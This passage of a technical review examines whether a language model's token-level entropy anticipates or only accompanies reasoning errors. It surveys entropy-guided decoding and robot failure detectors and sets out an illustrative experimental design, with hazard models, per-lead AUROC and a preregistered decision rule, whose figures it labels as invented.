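$$p = e^{-d/T},$$

where $T$ controls the balance between accuracy and variety. Sampling keeps the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to no more than $p$.

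Suppose $T = 2$ and five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 1.33 nats. If the tokens begin the names of five possible screenwriters for a film and the extrapolated entropy is 0.3 nats, the threshold is 0.60 and only the first token remains. If they are five ways to begin a sentence and the extrapolated entropy is 1.3 nats, the threshold is 0.98 and four tokens remain.

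Preventing an error by narrowing the choice of tokens only requires a risk estimate at the position where the error would occur, just before the token is sampled. A signal with a lead of zero, in the sense used for onset forecasting, is therefore enough, even if entropy is normal at every earlier token. But the method cannot prevent a firm misconception, because when the most probable token is false, narrowing the choice makes the error more likely.

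The researchers tested REAL sampling with Pythia 6.9B on FactualityPrompts, which compares generated sentences with Wikipedia. They also had people compare REAL's continuations of 100 prompts with those from ordinary top-p sampling. The judges preferred REAL overall in 29.5% of comparisons and top-p in 17%, with ties in the rest. On factuality alone, they preferred REAL in 26% and top-p in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers combined REAL with contrastive decoding, the judges preferred the combination on factuality in 35.5% of comparisons and top-p in 21.5%, which was a significant difference.

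Setting the threshold from the language model's own entropy worked much worse than setting it from the small model's predictions. A rule based on raw entropy restricts harmless choices of wording as much as risky ones.

### Comparisons with random triggers

Of the two systems that choose positions within a solution, only REWIND has a control with random positions. Ding and colleagues kept the ten random cuts per block and varied where the additional cut fell, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500:

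| Position of the additional cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional cut | 72.6% |
| A random punctuation mark or line break in the draft | 73.2% |
| The entropy peak | 74.2% |
| A random position near the peak, moved back to punctuation | 75.2% |
| The sharpest rise near the peak, moved back to punctuation (REWIND) | 77.6% |

Adding a random cut improved accuracy by 0.6 points. Keeping the cut near the entropy peak added another 2.0 points, and choosing the sharpest rise added 2.4 more.

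The last four rows have the same number of cuts, but their token use may differ because an earlier cut requires more new text. Ten random cuts per block raise token use from about 1 to 8.84 times that of a single solution, so each cut adds roughly 0.78 times the tokens of a single solution. The guided cut adds 0.42 times. The random control therefore probably used more tokens than REWIND, so extra computation does not explain REWIND's advantage.

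The lower compute use also suggests that the guided cuts fell later in the draft. If late cuts are generally more useful, REWIND could beat a random cut even if entropy gave no information about where the errors were. A control with random cuts at the same typical distance from the end would test this.

The evidence is also statistically weak. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.56 points for REWIND and 2.03 for random cuts alone. If every figure in the table averages three runs with a similar spread, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 1.5 points. REWIND's 4.4-point advantage over a random punctuation mark is then fairly convincing, but the separate steps of 2.0 and 2.4 points that make it up are not.

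Closely related signals also did much worse than entropy. Accuracy was 70.6% when the cut was guided by the lowest top-token probability and 71.8% when it was guided by the smallest gap between the two most likely tokens. Both are below the result without an additional cut, although these measures usually change together with entropy. Allowing cuts at more punctuation marks lowered REWIND's accuracy to 74.0%. The advantage may therefore depend on details of the set-up or be partly due to chance.

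Zhu and colleagues do not compare GUARD with random or evenly spaced branching. The closest method in their experiments is α1, which inserts transition words at random during the first part of the reasoning and later forces it to end. With the 7B model, α1 reached 55.6% using 5,200 tokens, while GUARD reached 59.8% using 6,700. But α1 also differs from GUARD in that it does not branch and has a different stopping rule. A fair control would branch at random steps as often as GUARD does and keep everything else the same.

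d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro revisited every answer, so selecting answers by entropy can be compared with selecting them at random. In mathematics, a random fifth of the answers would gain 8.41 points on average from second attempts. The fifth with the highest entropy gained more from the same number of attempts. Entropy therefore helps decide which answers to revisit, but the system uses it only after the answers are complete.

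Ordinary top-p sampling is a natural control for REAL sampling because it applies the same threshold at every token. At equal diversity, REAL produced more factual text than top-p sampling across the whole range of settings that Chang and colleagues tested, but it increased decoding time by about 11%. This result supports using their estimate of residual entropy to judge the risk of error at the next token, though not entropy in general, since raw entropy performed poorly.

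## How to test whether uncertainty predicts failure

Even when a system repairs an error, we may not learn when the uncertainty arose, and most forecasting studies did not mark where the errors began. To determine when uncertainty arises, an experiment has to locate the first error in each output, measure uncertainty at fixed distances before it, and compare those values with the uncertainty in correct outputs for the same question. All sample sizes, thresholds and results in the following design are invented, except where a named study reports them.

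### Tasks and samples

The tasks need steps that someone can check, because an answer key shows that a solution went wrong but not where. Multi-step arithmetic problems like the tank problem are suitable, since the program that generates a problem can also calculate every intermediate quantity.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give an example of an error whose starting point is easy to locate. They asked Qwen3-8B several times for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$. In one solution, the model reached the correct answer, 97. In another, it calculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33, so it rejected 97 and answered 353. The error begins at the token that starts "13", however long the model continues afterwards.

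The researchers choose 400 questions that the model solved 20% to 80% of the time in a pilot, because they can't compare right and wrong solutions to a question that the model always or never solves. They generate 50 new solutions to each question, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, and store the full next-token distribution at every position. Greedy decoding would produce only one solution per question and would never select an improbable token where the distribution has low entropy.

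The statistical models are fitted on 240 questions and tested on another 160, with all 50 solutions to a question kept in the same group. Jiang and colleagues recommend this grouping when the aim is to predict performance on new questions. If each question's solutions were split between the groups, a predictor could learn which questions are hard and appear to forecast errors in individual solutions.

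### Dating the onset and the fork

In this experiment, the onset is the first token that makes a statement false or a step invalid. If the rate in "the tank fills at 10 litres a minute" is wrong, the onset is "10". A program checks the numbers, and two judges independently mark the onset in the text. The judges cannot see the uncertainty values, because a visible spike could influence where they place the error. The researchers also hide the final answer so that the judges read right and wrong solutions equally closely. If the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, the solution still has an onset.

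Robotics researchers have faced the same labelling problem with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) labelled 500 runs from each of three such models frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly deviated from its task and, if it recovered, when it returned to normal. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) had trained an earlier detector on labels for whole runs, which treat even the normal beginning of a failed run as failure. Similar labels for text would count the opening words of a wrong solution as errors, so a signal that only reflected the problem's difficulty would look like an early warning.

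Dated labels seem to help, although the two detectors also differ in other ways. On new tasks, the simpler version of the *FailureSpot* detector had a moment-by-moment AUROC of 0.905 for one robot model, compared with 0.766 for the corresponding version of *SAFE*. *FailureSpot* also scored higher for a second model (0.858 against 0.819), but slightly lower for a third (0.630 against 0.647). To save work, Ma and colleagues trained on dated labels only for the runs about which a preliminary detector was most uncertain. This is sensible for training, but a timing study should choose which solutions to label at random, so that the selection does not affect the measured relation between uncertainty and error.

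The researchers need to locate the forks separately, which they do using rollouts for 200 of the wrong solutions. Running 64 rollouts from every token of a 300-token solution would take 19,200 in total. Testing every sixteenth token first, and then each of the 15 tokens inside the interval where the chance of success falls most, reduces this to about 2,200, but it can miss a fall and recovery within one interval. The largest of many noisy falls will also tend to look larger than it is, so new rollouts should measure its size. If answer entropy is among the predictors, it also needs its own rollouts, because using the same samples for predictor and outcome can inflate the result, as it did in Cochran's study.

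The researchers then run the timing analysis separately for onsets and forks, because a spike in uncertainty can precede one and coincide with the other, as in the tank example.

### How late labels and smoothing create a false lead

Uncertainty that rises only at the moment of an error can appear to rise before it if the error is labeled late or if the uncertainty is averaged over a window that includes later tokens. Suppose the first false token is at position 60, where entropy is 2.3 nats, and entropy is 0.3 nats at every other position.

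A centred seven-token average at position 57 covers tokens 54 to 60, so it already includes the spike:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.3 + 2.3}{7} \approx 0.59 \text{ nats}.$$

The table gives the values in this invented example.

| Position | Entropy | Centred seven-token average | Average of the latest seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 57 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 60 (error) | 2.3 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
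| 63 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

When an error and a rise in uncertainty both begin at token 60, a centred seven-token average rises at token 57, three tokens early. If a judge also places the error's onset three tokens late, at token 63, the false lead grows to six tokens. An average of the latest seven tokens does not rise before token 60, so the experiment uses only trailing averages.

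A minority of late labels is enough to mislead. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.80 at the true onset and 0.50 at every other position, and judges place 20% of the labels three tokens late. Three tokens before the labelled onset, the AUROC is

$$0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.56.$$

If the judges label an error a few tokens after it occurs, uncertainty that only accompanies the error would look like a weak early warning. To measure this delay, the researchers insert errors at known positions in correct solutions and have the judges label them along with the others. If 95% of the labels are no more than three tokens late, only a rise in uncertainty at least four tokens before the label counts as evidence of anticipation. Natural errors can be harder to locate than inserted ones, so the researchers also check how much the two judges disagree.

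Such delays could matter in *FailureSpot* too. In two examples, the detector raised its alarm shortly before the labelled onset, but the annotators had marked the moment of *clear* deviation, which may come later than the first faulty movement.

### A model of the risk at each token

Once the onsets have dates, a discrete-time hazard model can relate them to uncertainty. Medical researchers use such models to predict events such as death. In this approach, as Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) explain in *Survival prediction models*, the hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given interval if it has not happened before. Here each interval is one token. For solution $i$ with an onset at $d_i$,

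$$h_{it} = P(d_i = t \mid d_i \ge t, \text{ information available before token } t).$$

The model makes the log-odds of an onset a sum of several terms:

$$\log\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = a(t) + c_{\text{type}(i,t)} + m_{q(i)} + \sum_{k=0}^{K} b_k H_{i,t-k}.$$

The term $a(t)$ is a smooth function of position, $c$ depends on the type of token, and $m$ depends on the question. The coefficient $b_k$ gives the change in the log-odds for each additional nat of entropy $k$ tokens earlier. With $K = 20$, the model covers the current position and the 20 before it.

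Each solution contributes one row per token, up to and including its onset. A solution with an onset at token 60 therefore contributes 59 rows without an onset and one with an onset. A correct solution of 200 tokens contributes 200 rows without an onset. A solution that reaches a 1,000-token limit without an error contributes 1,000 such rows, even though an error might have come later. Excluding unfinished solutions would bias the data towards short ones. Standard logistic regression software can fit the model to these rows. The fitting doesn't use the test questions, so the researchers estimate $m$ for those questions from the error rates in the pilot.

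Suppose the hazard at some token is 0.2% and $b_5$ is 0.5. If the entropy five tokens earlier is two nats higher, the odds are multiplied by $e^{0.5 \times 2}$, or 2.7, and the hazard rises to about 0.54%. The risk at any one token therefore stays low even when the relation is strong.

The model includes token type and position because errors are more common in some places than in others. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled the false parts of 157 biographies that ChatGPT had written. About 34% of nouns were in hallucinated passages, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. The rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six. Suppose entropy is high at the start of a sentence, where many openings are possible, and a number usually follows ten tokens later. Entropy at lag 10 would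 then predict errors even if an uncertain opening did not make the number more likely to be wrong. So $a(t)$ should include position within the sentence as well as within the whole solution.

Every predictor must use only information available before token $t$ is drawn. The token's type is not yet known, so the model uses the type that the prefix suggests, such as a number after an equals sign. The surprisal of token $t$ is also unknown, but the surprisals of earlier tokens are allowed. Predictors also can't use the solution's final length or any score that compares a token's entropy with the average over the finished text, because both depend on later tokens.

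### Earlier uncertainty with and without the current token

Entropies at neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated, which makes the separate coefficients unstable. Testing each lag by itself also invites false positives. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A joint test avoids this by testing a single null hypothesis,

$$b_1 = b_2 = \dots = b_K = 0.$$

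Its statistic is

$$W = \hat b^{\top} V^{-1} \hat b,$$

where $\hat b$ contains the estimates for lags 1 to 20 and $V$ is their covariance matrix. If earlier entropy is unrelated to the onset once the other terms are in the model, $W$ follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, and a value above 31.4 is significant at the 5% level. Solutions to the same question are not independent, so the calculation of $V$ has to treat them as a group. To guard against late labels, the researchers repeat the test using only lags 4 to 20.

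Fitting the statistical model without lag 0, the entropy at the current token, tests whether earlier entropy forecasts the onset at all. Adding lag 0 then tests whether earlier entropy provides any information beyond the current entropy. The results can differ because earlier uncertainty may affect the onset through the current token. In the tank problem, a language model that is uncertain whether to add or subtract the leak might write the vague phrase "the rate is", which leaves the entropy high at the number that follows. Entropy would have risen before the error, but including the entropy at the number could make the earlier rise look irrelevant. A non-significant result for earlier entropy when lag 0 is included therefore does not rule out an early warning.

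When the model includes lag 0, a significant joint test does not establish that uncertainty anticipates errors. Suppose errors occur where entropy jumps, so that the risk depends on $H_t - H_{t-1}$. Then $b_0$ is positive and $b_1$ is negative, and the joint test can be significant because of $b_1$. But the jump happens at the error, and the low entropy one token earlier is not a warning. The main test of anticipation is therefore the one without lag 0.

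It is safer to compare how well the models with and without lag 0 predict onsets on the 160 test questions than to compare their coefficients. If the coefficients for earlier lags halve when lag 0 is added, that does not necessarily mean half of the effect passes through the current entropy. Pratschke, Haase and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis*, cite the objection that such changes in hazard ratios have no causal interpretation. The objection concerns Cox models, which treat time as continuous, but logistic coefficients can also change when a predictor unrelated to the others is added.

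### AUROC at each lead

The hazard model tests for a relation, and the AUROC at each lead measures its strength. The researchers match every wrong solution with correct solutions to the same question. If the error is at token 60, they compare the entropy at token 55 in both solutions for a lead of five tokens. The two solutions may be at different stages at that token, so the correct one should also be about to calculate the same quantity as the wrong one. Matching the stage also matters at lead 0, because *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that entropy peaks at the first answer token even in ordinary factual answers.

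The table shows invented results for three hypotheses. The rows marked "all questions" compare errors with correct solutions to any question, and those marked "same question" use only the matched solutions.

| Hypothesis | Comparison | Lead 0 | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | All questions | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accompaniment | Same question | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
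| Anticipation | All questions | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Anticipation | Same question | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Question difficulty | All questions | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Question difficulty | Same question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If uncertainty only accompanies errors, the AUROC is high at the token where the error begins and at chance one token earlier, whereas if uncertainty anticipates errors, the AUROC stays above chance at earlier tokens, even when the right and wrong solutions answer the same question. A segment average, like the one in which Zhu and colleagues found a peak, can't separate the two hypotheses because it combines tokens at different distances from the start of the error.

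Question difficulty alone can produce an AUROC of 0.65 at every lead, just as it can raise the AUROC of a score computed from the prompt. This happens, for example, if entropy depends only on whether a question is hard, and hard questions account for 65% of the wrong solutions and 35% of the right ones. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same question removes this effect.

The comparison with correct solutions uses some hindsight, because nobody knows at token 55 which solutions will stay correct to the end. As a check, the researchers repeat the comparison with every solution that is still error-free at token 60, including those that go wrong later.

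Researchers can also test whether sustained uncertainty or a brief spike better predicts errors by replacing the separate lags with the mean entropy of the preceding 20 tokens and the amount by which the highest entropy exceeds that mean. The statistical model must include both measures, because either one alone could reflect the effect of the other. It also needs the highest surprisal among the 20 tokens to capture localised surprise.

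### Measuring how early an alarm comes

A practical warning system also needs a threshold. Gu and colleagues measured how far into a run, as a fraction of its length, their robot's failure score first crossed the threshold and raised an alarm. They averaged this detection time over the failed runs, counting a run without an alarm as 1. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, which presents the FAIL-Detect system, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also measured detection time from the start of the run.

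Neither measure gives the time between the alarm and the error. If a failure begins 70% of the way through a run, an alarm at 5% looks like excellent early detection but could be a false alarm that happened to occur in a failed run. A detector that raised an alarm at the start of every run would have a detection time near zero. Both studies guard against that extreme by also reporting accuracy, which drops if the detector flags successful runs.

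If a missed failure is counted as a detection time of 1, the average detection time doesn't distinguish missed failures from late detections. A detector that catches half of the failures at 0.2 and misses the rest has an average detection time of 0.6, the same as one that catches every failure at 0.6.

Both Gu et al. and Ma et al. also labelled when failures began, and compared the average onset with the average alarm. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. Suppose one run starts to fail at 20% of its length and the alarm comes at 70%, while another starts to fail at 80% and the alarm comes at 10%. The average alarm, at 40%, comes before the average onset, at 50%, even though the first alarm was far too late and the second may have had nothing to do with the failure.

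For text, the researchers therefore calculate the lead separately for each solution. They report the share of onsets with an alarm in the preceding 20 tokens, the median lead, and the number of false alarms per thousand tokens. At two alarms per thousand tokens, random alarms would precede about 4% of onsets by 20 tokens or less. If a monitor with the same alarm rate raised an alarm within that window before 30% of onsets, it would be well above chance but would still miss most errors.

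Functional conformal prediction, used in the robotics studies, is a useful way to set the threshold. It uses scores from successful runs to calculate a threshold that varies over time. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, a new successful run stays below it from start to finish. At $\alpha = 0.05$, no more than about 5% of correct solutions should trigger an alarm. A varying threshold suits mathematical reasoning, where entropy often falls as the solution proceeds and a fixed threshold would be too strict at the start or too lax at the end.

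The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used for calibration. In FAIL-Detect's tests with physical robots, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run that started under unfamiliar ones, such as a crumpled towel. The text experiment should therefore include a model from another developer and tasks not used for fitting or calibration, such as calendar problems.

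*SAFE* shows how much testing on held-out tasks can matter. One baseline measured how close a robot model's activations were to those from earlier successes and failures. In one simulator, its AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.53 on new ones. The average entropy of the action tokens, which encode the robot's movements, scored only 0.50 on new tasks for one model and 0.59 for another. The simpler *SAFE* detector reached 0.73 and 0.80 for the same two models. Entropy might do better on text, but these results are a reason to test it alongside a detector trained on activations.

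### Resampling from the same prefix

Uncertainty can predict later errors even if the choices made at uncertain tokens have no effect on them. To test for an effect, the researchers choose 300 high-entropy positions and match each with a low-entropy position in a solution to the same question. Both positions come at a similar stage and before the same kind of token, and the text before each contains no errors. The two most likely tokens at each position must also be acceptable in themselves, so that any false statement comes later.

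From each position, they generate 100 rollouts with the model forced to continue with one of these two tokens, and 100 with the other. Both sets start from the same prefix and the question is equally difficult for both, so a systematic difference in their error rates must come from the choice of token.

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and errors follow in 20% of rollouts after one and 35% after the other. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, $r(v)$ the error rate after it and $\bar r$ the average error rate weighted by probability, the typical effect of the draw is

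$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,|r(v) - \bar r|.$$

Here $\bar r$ is 27.5% and $D$ is 7.5 percentage points. At a low-entropy position, the two tokens might have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and error rates of 20% and 50%. The error rates differ by more, but the second token is so unlikely that $D$ is only about 1.2 percentage points.

Part of this contrast follows from the arithmetic, because a draw with a nearly certain result cannot matter much on average, so the low-entropy positions serve mainly as a baseline. How often $D$ is large at high-entropy positions is more informative. If $D$ is close to zero at nearly all of them, most of the uncertainty is harmless, as in a choice between "so" and "thus". The researchers should also report the unweighted gap, which shows how much a rare token matters when it occurs.

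Sampling noise can create an apparent effect. If the true error rate is 20% after either token, the rates measured from 100 rollouts of each will differ by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Using half of the rollouts to decide which token leads to more errors and the other half to measure the gap removes this bias. If the choice of token makes no difference, the measured gap then averages zero.

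A positive result would mean that choices at uncertain positions affect later errors, so checking before such a choice could prevent some of them. It would not mean that entropy itself causes errors, since changing a distribution's entropy requires changing its probabilities.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

Researchers who test several leads, two kinds of date and more than one measure of uncertainty could easily find one favourable result and base their conclusion on it. They should therefore register the decision rule before generating the main data, as Cochran did. The rule should include a numerical limit for claiming that an effect is absent. In this rule, an AUROC must be at least 0.55 to count as a useful signal, and all intervals are 95% intervals.

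| Result on the test questions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The joint test of lags 4 to 20 is significant without lag 0, and the same-question interval at a lead of five tokens is entirely above 0.55 | Uncertainty anticipates errors |
| The same-question interval is entirely above 0.55 at lead 0 and entirely below it at 5, 10 and 20 tokens | Uncertainty only accompanies errors |
| Every all-questions interval is above 0.55, and every same-question interval is below it | Uncertainty reflects question difficulty |
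| Anything else | Undecided |

The rule requires an interval below 0.55 because a non-significant result could simply come from too little data. If the same-question AUROC varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, its average over 160 questions has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{160}} \approx 0.016,$$

and the interval extends about 0.03 on either side. An estimate of 0.50 would then rule out a useful signal, and an estimate of 0.62 would establish one. An estimate of 0.56 would leave the matter undecided. The intervals must come from resampling whole questions, because 50 solutions to one question provide less information than single solutions to 50 questions.

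The rule applies separately to onsets and forks. A conclusion about language models in general would also require the same result on the held-out tasks and the other model. The resampling test does not belong in the table because it concerns the effect of the choices rather than their timing.

### What access to commercial models allows

The full experiment requires every next-token probability, so outside researchers can run it only on models whose weights are public. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, and Claude models returned none. The longer lists they recorded for open models covered about 99% of the probability. Companies can change these limits, so a new study would have to check them again.

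A list of 20 tokens can understate the entropy considerably. Suppose the 20 tokens cover 90% of the probability and the least likely of them has 0.01. The other 10% adds at least

$$0.10 \times \log\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.46 \text{ nats},$$

which is the case if ten unlisted tokens have 0.01 each. If it is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, it adds 1.15 nats. The uncertainty about the true value is largest where the distribution is flat, which is where an entropy alarm should respond. Researchers could still test the entropy of the listed tokens as a signal in its own right.

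Some parts of the experiment need other kinds of access. Rollouts require a service that lets users set the beginning of the model's output and have the model continue from there. Pasting the unfinished solution into a new question isn't equivalent, because it changes the prefix. If a company withholds the text of the model's reasoning, judges can't determine when errors occur in it.

Itkin used entropy from an open model, which is no substitute for the commercial model's own entropy. Only the companies that make the leading commercial models, and researchers they give access to, can run the complete test on those models.
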